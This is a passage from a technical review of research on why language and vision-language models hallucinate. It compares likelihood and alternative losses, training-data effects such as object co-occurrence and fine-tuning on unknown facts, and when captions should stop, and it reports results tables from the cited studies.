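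Verine and colleagues also varied the temperature. Lowering it raised precision and reduced coverage in nearly every setting. Raising it did not reliably increase coverage. On competitive programming problems and stories, coverage barely improved before it fell, and in the multiplication task it rose at first and then dropped to zero. The exception was the Python problems, where likelihood-trained OLMo-1B reached its best coverage, 47%, at a temperature of 1.6.

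Raising the sampling temperature fails to bring out valid alternatives because few tokens are acceptable at most positions, and the many wrong ones gain probability too. By one estimate, 90% of the probability in programming text sits on about 0.03% of the vocabulary, or 15 tokens out of 50,000. If one correct token has a probability of 99% and 50,000 wrong ones share the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 1.5 raises the wrong tokens' combined share to 63%.

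They therefore recommend training for coverage and then lowering the temperature. On the Python problems, c-Div at a temperature of 1 slightly beat likelihood at 1.6, with 21% precision and 50% coverage against 20% and 47%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, precision rose from 6.7% to 8.7% while coverage stayed at 49%. The advantage was clearer on the multiplication task. Temperature could vary for both losses, so sharpening alone doesn't explain these gains, but they are small outside the toy task.

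In several of these tests, losses that encourage even more coverage than likelihood improved the trade-off. This is some evidence against the simple version of the likelihood explanation, which blames the whole problem on too much coverage and so predicts that the trade-off would get worse. However, precision on stories and programs is not the same as factual accuracy, and the new losses were sometimes less stable to train.

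### Distillation, where the target is known

The reverse KL is impractical for ordinary training because nobody knows p for new text. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model, whose probabilities are available for every token, so researchers can switch the direction of the KL without changing anything else.

Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems using forward and reverse KL. With every teacher they tried, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training text came from the teacher or the student. The source of the text had only a third to a half as large an effect as the choice of KL. In a smaller model, however, reverse KL also raised entropy once the teacher became too hard to imitate. The usual claim that reverse KL narrows a model's output can therefore fail when the student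 has far too little capacity to match the teacher.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that a student trained with reverse KL was highly uncertain at 6.8% of tokens, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.8 points for students of three sizes, and raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Lower entropy therefore did not mean better answers, and if forward KL mainly produced errors, average accuracy should have fallen.

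Neither study measured hallucination. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) did in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, but they changed the training targets and kept the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training treats the next word in the text as the only right answer. They added a term that rewards the model for matching a larger teacher model's probabilities. After "The student did well in", for example, the teacher might give "physics" a probability of 0.35 and "maths" 0.32. They believe one-word targets make models overconfident, which is the opposite of the complaint that likelihood training spreads probability too widely.

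Training on one-word targets still moves a model towards the frequencies in the data, so the argument is weaker than it looks. A teacher model can help most where a context is too rare for those frequencies to be reliable.

After about an hour of fine-tuning on general instructions, the students summarised news articles, and a separate model scored how well each summary agreed with its article. At the largest teacher weight, scores on BBC articles rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama-2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the gains were 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points. Llama-2 got worse on a second hallucination measure for both sets of articles. Even the consistent gains can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the students received information from teachers two to nine times their size, and Llama-2 also trained on extra text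 that its teacher had written.

### Captions with a matched control

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, ran an image-captioning experiment with the control that most of the text studies lack. To stop models from mentioning a toilet whenever an image shows a bathroom, they masked one object word in each human caption and had a language model fill the gap with a plausible alternative. This produced about 650,000 captions that mentioned absent objects. They labelled these captions as hallucinated and added them to the training data.

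Some models were trained on the enlarged dataset with ordinary likelihood. Others used counterfactual likelihood, which aims to fit the data as they would look if the hallucinated label were independent of the image. The implicit version adds a penalty when the network's representations of images differ between the two labels. In the explicit version, the model also writes a caption for the opposite label, and a second network checks whether the caption fits that label.

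| Training | Captions with an absent object | Captions that people judged accurate | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, original data | 7.3% | 60.2% | 106.7 |
| Likelihood, enlarged data | 8.0% | 54.3% | 102.1 |
| Implicit counterfactual | 6.8% | 66.9% | 105.2 |
| Explicit counterfactual | 7.0% | 69.1% | 105.5 |

On the enlarged dataset, the implicit loss lowered the hallucination rate by 1.2 percentage points relative to likelihood, or about 60 captions in a test set of 5,000. Compared with likelihood training on the original data, the improvement was only half a point. CIDEr stayed close to its original level and people found the counterfactual captions more informative, so the models did not gain accuracy simply by mentioning less.

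This is evidence that the loss affects hallucination, but it supports a different diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute hallucination to models associating objects that often appear together, and their loss targets that association rather than the penalty for leakage. The explicit version also uses judgements from a pretrained image-and-text network. Preference training, a more recent approach to captions, likewise adds comparisons between good and bad outputs to the original data.

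### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would change only the loss, from the start of pretraining, and keep the text, its order and the amount of computation the same. No run would use labels, teachers or filters that the others lacked. GOLD and truncation begin from a likelihood-trained model, and the GPT-2, OLMo, Llama and Qwen experiments change the loss only after likelihood pretraining, so these models have already spread their probability before the new loss has any effect.

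The comparison would also have to cover a range of temperatures, including greedy decoding, and count the true and false statements each model can produce. If both losses gave the same curve of errors against coverage, the new loss would achieve nothing that changing the temperature could not. A corpus of generated biographies, like the one Miao and Kearns used, would make both counts exact. Researchers could also add a known number of false statements to the corpus to test whether a loss helps only when the data are noisy.

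None of these experiments meets all of those conditions. Wu and colleagues' pretraining runs came closest in scale, but they were meant to provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The factual ratings for truncation were of output from an LSTM with a special decoder, and the multiplication experiment counted false equations only in small models. None of these studies measures how much the loss itself contributes to false statements in large models, though the small gains that remain after a change of temperature suggest that the contribution may be modest.

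## How training data leads models to name absent objects and unknown facts

New losses bring only modest gains, so it remains possible that models simply learn from their training examples to produce unsupported content. A likelihood-trained model reproduces the frequencies in its data. If captions usually mention forks with plates, or replies usually add details that their source lacks, the model will tend to do the same.

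### From the plate to the fork

Suppose that three quarters of the training photographs of a plate of food also show a fork. Before the model uses any other detail of a new photograph, the odds of a fork are 3 to 1. The new photograph has no fork, and the image encoder produces a signal that is twice as common for photographs without forks as for those with them. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, so a calibrated model gives the fork a probability of 60%, and a decoder that always takes the most probable word will write "fork". If the signal were clearer, and 30 times as common without a fork, the probability would drop to 9%.

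On this account, the model extracts limited information from the image and fills the gaps with what its language prior makes likely, because doing so lowers the likelihood loss. Errors should then follow the language prior most closely in the models that extract the least information from the image.

Rohrbach and colleagues found this pattern in 2018. They compared the captioning systems' errors with the predictions of the image-only model and the text-only language model from the earlier broccoli example. Their image consistency score is the average probability that the image model gives to the wrongly named objects. Their language consistency score is the average of 1/rank for those objects in the language model's predictions, so a first choice scores 1 and a fourth choice scores 0.25. They then removed parts of the TopDown captioning system one at a time. The full system named an absent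 object in 10.8% of its captions, and a version without access to separate image regions did so in 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions, while the other versions' errors were closer to the image model's.

Early in training, the simplest captioner made errors that resembled the language model's, but its later errors resembled the image model's. This suggests that the network learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the picture. Most systems hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object, usually after words such as "sitting" or "on top of". They also tended to add absent laptops to captions of photographs of cats.

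Rohrbach and colleagues also tested the systems on pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions. The share of TopDown's captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and the simplest captioner's from 15.4% to 21.3%. Reliance on familiar pairs would produce this increase, although new combinations may also be harder to recognise.

Newer models inherit some of these pairings directly. According to *Causal-LLaVA* (2025), developers usually build instruction data for vision-language models from older collections such as MSCOCO, the photographs that Rohrbach and colleagues used. Generating examples automatically then worsens the imbalance in which objects appear together. In LLaVA, objects that often appear together had tightly clustered internal representations after the image passed through the projection module. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations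 in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) also reports a correlation, between hallucination in two models of indoor 3D scenes and how often objects occur, and occur together, in the training data.

### Failures of sight and failures of expectation

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, found that models sometimes invent objects even when they have good enough internal information about the image, so a poor view is not the whole problem. They covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set and asked models whether the object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly said yes for 95.4% of the original photographs, but it also said yes for 51% of the masked ones. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen2-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model wrongly said yes for 5.8% of the masked objects, compared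 with 22.2% for the 7-billion model and 35.8% for the 72-billion model.

They then trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations. A classifier using the last-layer representations of the image correctly classified whether the object was there about 95% of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right only 81% of the time. Absent objects in a caption also scored higher when they often co-occur with objects in the image. When a photograph showed a remote control, for instance, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects.

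Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the output layer, which turns representations into words. Retraining only that layer (about 2% of the parameters) to give less probability to the model's own false phrases reduced hallucination. But a classifier trained to answer a single question may extract information that is not in a form the model can use, and *Causal-LLaVA* finds co-occurrence effects much earlier in the network. Black patches are also unusual in photographs, and someone who saw one above a keyboard might reasonably guess that it hid a monitor.

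Even with these doubts, the gap between 95% and 81% is hard to explain by training data alone. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would use any information that improved its predictions, so co-occurrence in the data cannot explain why a model fails to use helpful information about the image.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, separate the possible causes by asking a model four questions about each image. For a baseball scene, the first three are whether the image contains a baseball bat, which is present, a statue, which is absent and unrelated, and a baseball cap, which is absent but expected. The fourth is, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A correct answer must reject the assumption that there is a cap. They chose the expected objects by calculating which ones most often appear alongside the objects in the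 image. The table gives the share of correct answers for images with objects from MSCOCO's own labels.

| Model | Present object | Absent, unrelated | Absent, expected | Absent, assumed by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
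| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues take the first two columns to measure visual perception and attribute the drop in the third to learned co-occurrence. The drop is large for three of the models, but poor perception may still cause some of it, because expected objects are often harder to rule out than statues. In the baseball scene, for example, the researchers' own object detector reported a cap, which a later check removed. The fourth column uses the same image and absent object as the third, so the further drop comes from the question.

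The prompt can also state a false belief. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 124 generated scenes, each with one object that is present but out of place and one that is missing but expected. It puts statements of increasing confidence before the question, such as "I am certain there is no object in the image", and scores each model's resistance to them from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91, GPT-5.2 85, Claude Opus 4.6 81, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 62 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 22. LLaVA scored below the 50 that a model would get by always answering yes.

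The same benchmark also scores sight separately, by testing whether a model recognises the out-of-place object in a close crop. InstructBLIP-7B scored 89 for sight, slightly above GPT-5.2 at 88, but only 8 for resisting the prompt. The sight score penalises only failures to see an object that is present, so it favours models that tend to say yes. The newest models were still far better than the older open ones at resisting false prompts. This does not show that their co-occurrence priors are weaker, because deferring to a user's statement is a separate habit that models could have learned in post-training.

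### Training texts that go beyond their source

Sometimes the training text contains the unsupported content. WikiBio, a dataset for writing biographies, pairs the table of facts at the top of a Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) cites a finding that 62% of these sentences contain information that is not in the table. Suppose a table gives only a footballer's name and year of birth, and the sentence adds that he plays for Leeds. Likelihood training teaches the model to predict "Leeds" from a name and a year. A model that matched this dataset perfectly would add information missing from the table to about 62% of its sentences, and these additions would be guesses unless it had learned the facts elsewhere.

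Here the fault is in the training data, and the model learns it through the loss. Neither the forward nor the reverse KL would penalise a model for copying the additions as often as they occur there. The invented weekdays in Kang and Hashimoto's headlines have the same origin.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked human replies in three dialogue datasets meant to teach models to base their replies on a given passage. Two linguists read 200 training replies from each dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the passage wholly failed to support 19.7% of the replies and partly failed to support another 42.3%. In the other two datasets, 66.5% and 63.9% of the replies were wholly or partly unsupported. Four crowd workers judged 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found 74.4% wholly or partly unsupported.

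Dziri and colleagues counted anything that the passage could not confirm, including true facts and personal opinions, so these figures do not mean that most of the replies were false. More than half of the unsupported content consisted of opinions, feelings and experiences. A remark such as "I love that band" is ordinary conversation for a person, but a model that learns to say it is learning to report an experience it never had.

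An accurate image caption can create the same mismatch. The person who writes it sees the whole photograph, but the model receives only the image encoder's output. If that output has no trace of a small fork at the edge of the photograph, a caption that mentions the fork trains the model to name one without evidence. The model can lower its loss only by learning when forks are likely, which strengthens the language prior.

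The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. In the test with black patches, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which can process images at higher resolution, wrongly affirmed 34% of the masked objects, compared with 51% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the two models also differ in other ways. A direct test would train the same model on captions with and without the details that its encoder misses.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

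A question-answering example can require a fact the model hasn't learned, just as a caption can include details the image encoder doesn't capture. The answer may be true, but the model has to produce it without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning on such examples teaches a model to make things up.

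They asked a base model, PaLM 2-S, each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classified the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the results on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. The damage came with longer training. A linear formula fitted the results well:

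test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Accuracy is in percent, and the other two quantities are shares of the fine-tuning set. If half of the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the extreme case, a model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts and then tested on the easiest questions, which the base model had always answered correctly. It got 95.6% of them right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

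Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model says when it does not know the answer. Their explanation starts from the loss. When a model cannot connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce the loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. They call this a "blind guess". It is the single distribution P, the same for every question, that minimises

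−Σ ln P(answer), summed over the unfamiliar examples

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to the unfamiliar ones changed so that half were B and half were C. A model that can't tell which answer is correct minimizes its loss on these questions by giving B and C a probability of 50% each. Its average loss is then 0.69, compared with 1.39 if it gives all four letters equal probability. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly across the four letters, the predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four.

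One model was trained on trivia questions in which the answers to unfamiliar examples had been replaced with "I don't know". It said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. A second model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen examples, and its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity. This supports the earlier argument that adding abstentions to the training data helps only if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge.

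Models also guess blindly when trained with reinforcement learning instead of likelihood. Their responses to unfamiliar questions moved towards whatever earned the most reward on average. A model learns what to guess about from the unfamiliar examples, while the training objective determines which guess is best.

### Removing the unknown facts

If unknown facts in the fine-tuning data cause errors, removing them should help, even with the same loss. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 3,468 ordinary instruction examples with the base model Qwen3-4B. One filter, taken from earlier work, removes claims that the base model considers improbable. The paper's own method asks the base model five questions about each claim, with two answers to each, and removes claims that it cannot consistently recall. If too little of a response is left, a refusal replaces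 it. A third method replaces the human responses with the base model's own.

They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported counts are calculated from the other columns.

| Training responses | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own responses | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
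| Low-probability claims removed | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Claims it cannot recall removed | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

The low-probability filter removed about a third of the unsupported claims and left the number of supported ones almost unchanged. This is strong evidence for the data account, because the model and the loss stayed the same. However, the filter resembles Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation, applied to single claims, so changes to the data and changes to the loss are not always easy to tell apart. The stricter method removed more errors, but it halved the number of supported claims, and the model declined to write about half of the people. Using the base model's own responses did not help, since those responses contain its errors.

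It is less clear whether fine-tuning on specialised material has the same effect in practice. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific text with the general models they came from. Overall, the scientific models were less factual and wrote with more certainty, even though they assigned lower probabilities to their own words. Individual pairs differed, though. SciTulu-7B scored slightly higher than its predecessor for factual support (0.632 against 0.627) but lower for giving references that exist (0.013 against 0.059). The comparison does not separate the effect of training on unknown facts from the effects of other changes in fine-tuning.

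### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found the same pattern. In their main model, a small Qwen, accuracy on facts it had known before fine-tuning rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall.

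They disagree with the usual explanation, which Gekhman's earlier paper had favoured, that the model picks up a habit of answering without knowledge. In their view, new facts overwrite old ones about similar names. To test this, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the random labels. With 10,000 places, they also tried names that were partly random:

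| Invented names | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 2.1 points |
| Mostly random | 3.8 points |
| Partly random | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 10.3 points |

A general habit of guessing should have appeared in all four cases, since every new fact was unknown. A shortage of storage should also have affected random labels once there were a million of them. The results fit interference better than either of these explanations. But they do not rule out learned guessing, because a model could easily tell a random label from a place name and guess only for labels.

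The dispute arises partly because the experiments measure different errors. Kaplan and Gekhman count wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, and forgetting explains those well. A habit of guessing should not by itself make a model forget that Milan is in Italy. Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model could never answer, where there is nothing to forget, and changing the labels directly changed its guesses. Forgetting and learning to guess could both occur in the same fine-tuning run.

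Changing the loss can limit the damage even if the unknown facts stay in the data. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format from known facts, then added a penalty for moving away from that copy's probabilities:

loss = cross-entropy + KL(saved copy‖current model)

With the added forward KL term, accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In ordinary instruction tuning, accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4. According to the likelihood explanation, this same divergence causes overgeneration, but it works here because the target is the model's own earlier knowledge.

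Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, instead used a loss that lets the model put probability on a special "reject" token when the training answer does not match what it has learned. This reduced hallucination in three models across six question-answering datasets. In both cases, the data contained unfamiliar facts, and ordinary cross-entropy trained the model to reproduce them in a harmful way.

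### When models make more errors than their data

A model that only copied its data would produce unsupported content at the same rate as the data. When it had not learned a fact, it would guess blindly, choosing each possible answer in proportion to how common it is. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the loss from such guessing as a baseline. If a fine-tuned model has a higher loss than this on people it has never read about, it is confident in wrong answers, which the paper counts as hallucination.

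Captioning models clearly name absent objects more often than the human captions in their data do. The CHAIR measure treats an object as present if any human caption for the image mentions it, so the human captions have an error rate of zero by definition. The systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested still named absent objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. The co-occurrence of objects can explain which absent objects the models named, but the models were not copying false captions.

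The ToTTo dataset, which pairs Wikipedia tables with descriptions that annotators edited to fit them, provides a similar test for text. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained a small network on it and had people judge sentences for which the network's average uncertainty was high, medium or low. The judges rated 41.3% of the high-uncertainty sentences faithful to the table, 78.9% of the medium ones and 99.0% of the low ones. About one in five medium-uncertainty sentences was therefore unfaithful, even though the training descriptions were nearly clean.

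For image captions, they also trained several copies of each model to split the uncertainty into two parts. The first is uncertainty the copies share, where all of them spread their probability over the same words, perhaps because the data allow several good choices. The second is disagreement, where each copy is sure of a different word because training has not settled which to use. Disagreement predicted absent objects better in all four kinds of model, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30 for shared uncertainty. These correlations are weak, but they point towards imperfect fit, the condition under which the likelihood loss should cause leakage.

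Dziri and colleagues made the most direct comparison by fine-tuning three systems on each dialogue dataset and having the same linguists judge 200 replies from each. DoHA processes the passage and the conversation with separate mechanisms, and CTRL is GPT-2 with added signals that steer it towards objective, supported replies.

| Replies with unsupported content | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
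|---|---|---|---|
| Human training replies | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

CTRL's hallucination rate matched that of its training data on two of the three datasets, given that differences of a few points could be chance in samples of 200. GPT-2's rate was 15 to 19 points higher than its data's on all three, which is too large a gap to be chance. CTRL's rate was low on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies there were supported and did not fit the conversation, often because CTRL copied the passage.

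Copying cannot account for GPT-2's excess. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it comes from exposure bias, the likelihood loss's sensitivity to noisy examples, patterns learned from internet text in pretraining, or decoding, but they did not test any of these. Decoding could easily have contributed, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. If the word "I" had a 62% probability of starting a reply, every reply would begin with "I" under this rule.

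## When an image description should stop

A model can also add unsupported content when it keeps writing after naming everything it can identify in an image. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), raising one model's length limit from 128 to 1,024 increased its hallucination rate from 33.1% to 37.0%. The model tended to write a concise passage first and then invent details. InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones, according to *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026). Stopping sooner would avoid some of these errors, but a model learns when to stop from the same likelihood loss used to train the rest of its output.

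### Stopping is a prediction

The end-of-sequence token competes with every other token at each step. A caption of 100 tokens trains the model 100 times to continue and once to stop. If the model currently gives the stop token a probability of q(stop), the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

q(stop) − 1 where the caption ends, and q(stop) where it continues

Suppose the model gives the stop token a probability, q(stop), of 0.3 after some sentence. If the training caption continues, the update lowers the stop token's score in proportion to 0.3, and if the caption ends, the update raises it in proportion to 0.7. These updates cancel on average when q(stop) equals the share of training captions that end in that kind of context. The model therefore learns to stop where the captions stop, which may be well after it has described what it can detect in the image.

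*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) attributes some of LLaVA's hallucinations to this mismatch. A language model wrote LLaVA's detailed training descriptions by combining notes from several annotators or vision systems into long paragraphs. These descriptions can include objects that LLaVA cannot make out, like the small fork in the earlier example. If LLaVA can make out only four of the seven objects in a description, likelihood training penalises it for stopping after the fourth and rewards it for guessing the fifth.

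LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to track how much of the image it has described. Yue and colleagues kept the text at the same length and changed what the model could see. Adding noise to the image made the stop token more likely at the ends of sentences. Attaching a second image or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description made it less likely. A model that had only learned a typical caption length would not react this way.

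Their remedy, selective EOS supervision (EOS stands for end of sequence), keeps the ordinary loss where a caption ends. Where the caption continues, it leaves the stop token out of the softmax:

q*(token v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum covers every token u except the stop token

For example, a model might give a probability of 0.40 to stopping and 0.36 to the caption's next word. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02, and the model can reduce it by taking probability away from stopping. The new rule leaves out the stop token, so the word's probability becomes 0.36/0.60 = 0.60 and the loss is 0.51, whatever score the stop token has.

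The selective loss biases the model towards stopping. If 10% of captions end after a certain sentence, the best likelihood fit gives the stop token a probability of 10% there. The selective loss is lowest when that probability is nearly 100%, because the loss doesn't penalize the stop token in the other 90% of cases. Yue and colleagues trained for only one epoch when they modified existing models, and they also tried an equal mixture of the two losses.

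They tested a data filter as well, with the ordinary loss. For each training example, a reference model gives two scores:

S_neg = −Σ ln [1 − q(stop)], summed over the positions where the text continues

S_pos = −ln q(stop), at the position where it ends

An example with a high S_neg trains the model not to stop at places where it was likely to stop. The filter removes the examples with the highest S_neg − S_pos. In the table below, recall is the share of the images' objects that the captions mention.

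| Model and training | Caption length | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among mentions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| Further training, selective loss | 76.2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-7B, likelihood | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Selective loss from the start of instruction tuning | 36.1 | 24.2% | 11.6% | 55.9% |
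| Likelihood, worst 20% of data removed | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Likelihood, random 20% removed | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Likelihood, best 20% removed | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

As a control, Yue and colleagues continued training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data with the ordinary likelihood loss. The hallucination rate fluctuated but stayed near its original level, so the change of loss caused the improvement. Part of the improvement came from describing less, since recall fell by 2.8 points, but cutting captions short or favouring the stop token during decoding gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall. For MiniGPT-v2, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 38.0% to 27.0% with no loss of recall (66.3% before and 66.6% after).

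The filter results show that the data matter too. Removing the worst or the best fifth of the examples barely changed the average length of the training text (168.2 and 176.8, against 178.3 originally), yet the model trained without the worst fifth wrote captions less than half as long as those of the model trained without the best fifth. The filter is noisy, though. Removing only the worst 10% brought no improvement, and removing a random 20% lowered the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image by two points.

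Both experiments concern a narrow fault in likelihood training. The loss trains the model to continue when the caption continues, whether or not the model can detect in the image what the caption describes next. The asymmetry between the two KL divergences does not directly cause this fault.

### Why errors come late

The usual explanation for errors near the end of a long answer is that earlier mistakes accumulate. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself was responsible. For three models and 500 images, they recorded where each description mentioned each object, as a fraction of the description's length. Objects that weren't in the image clustered towards the end. But these objects appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the images to a central square with about a third of the original area.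 They also appeared earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences describing the image and asked for other details, and each sentence added to the prompt after that moved them earlier still.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to context. A model has to stay consistent with what it has written, avoid repeating itself and produce an answer that seems complete. Once it has named all the objects it recognises, it adds likely ones. As further evidence, they compared which parts of the image the model attended to as it named each object. Attention concentrated on the relevant region when the object was present but was scattered when it was absent, even within the same description. The scattered patterns also resembled each other.

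The position results rule out token count alone as the cause. They do not separate the effect of context from the effect of running out of visible objects, because a cropped image has fewer objects to name and a request for other details excludes the obvious ones. Yue and colleagues' account predicts the same shift.

Zheng and colleagues had each image described with five different prompts and found that most hallucinations recurred. About 30% were objects that appeared in just one of the five answers. The likelihood explanation instead predicts scattered errors that change from one answer to the next. Recurring errors are more likely to come from something in the image that suggests the object, such as other objects that often appear with it.

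The researchers then tried to remove the errors without shortening the text. They looked for objects a model was likely to invent by replacing the stop token with "There is also" and letting it continue, and by separately asking it what might lie outside the frame. During decoding, they lowered the probability of the objects it had named. With greedy decoding, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. Average length barely changed, from 100.8 to 100.0, as did recall, from 80.3% to 80.1%, so saying less cannot explain the improvement.

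*CRoPS* (2026) reports that the image's influence on the next word also fades as a description grows. *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) describes a stopping rule based on this effect. The rule compares the model's predictions with and without the image for recurring words, such as "cat", and adjusts the stop token's score as the difference shrinks. But a shrinking difference is ambiguous, because after two mentions of a cat, the text alone makes a third likely, even if the model recognizes the cat in the image.

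### How much of the gain is silence

Developers now often reduce hallucination with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examines four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way. RLAIF-V learned from the judgements of other AI models, and CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on the CHAIR score. CSR learned from its own scores, adjusted by an image-text model, and HA-DPO used responses with inserted hallucinations as the bad examples.

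All four named fewer absent objects on 500 COCO photographs, and all four also missed more of the objects that were there. Recall fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. To find out how much of the improvement came from naming less, Lee made the original model stop earlier. He added a constant b to the stop token's score at every step, which under greedy decoding cuts the original caption at the first point where

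ln q(stop) + b ≥ ln q(most probable other token)

If, after a sentence, stopping has a probability of 0.02 and "The" has a probability of 0.40, the caption ends there once b reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. A single run of the model therefore gives the captions for every positive value of b. For each preference-trained version, Lee used half of the images to raise b until the original model's recall matched that version's, then compared the models on the other half.

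For example, 14.4% of the original model's object mentions were of absent objects, compared with 3.4% of RLAIF-V's, an improvement of 11.0 points. Stopping the original model early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall lowered that share to 7.7%. Early stopping thus reproduced 6.7 of the 11.0 points (61%), leaving 4.3. In the last two columns below, the first figure is for these photographs and the second is for another 500.

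| Model | Absent objects among mentions | Recall | Words | Kinds of object named | Gain reproduced by stopping | Gain left at equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 | 61%, 58% | 4.3, 5.0 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 | 77%, 61% | 2.4, 4.6 points |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 | 86%, 74% | 1.3, 2.5 points |
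| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 | too uncertain | none measurable |

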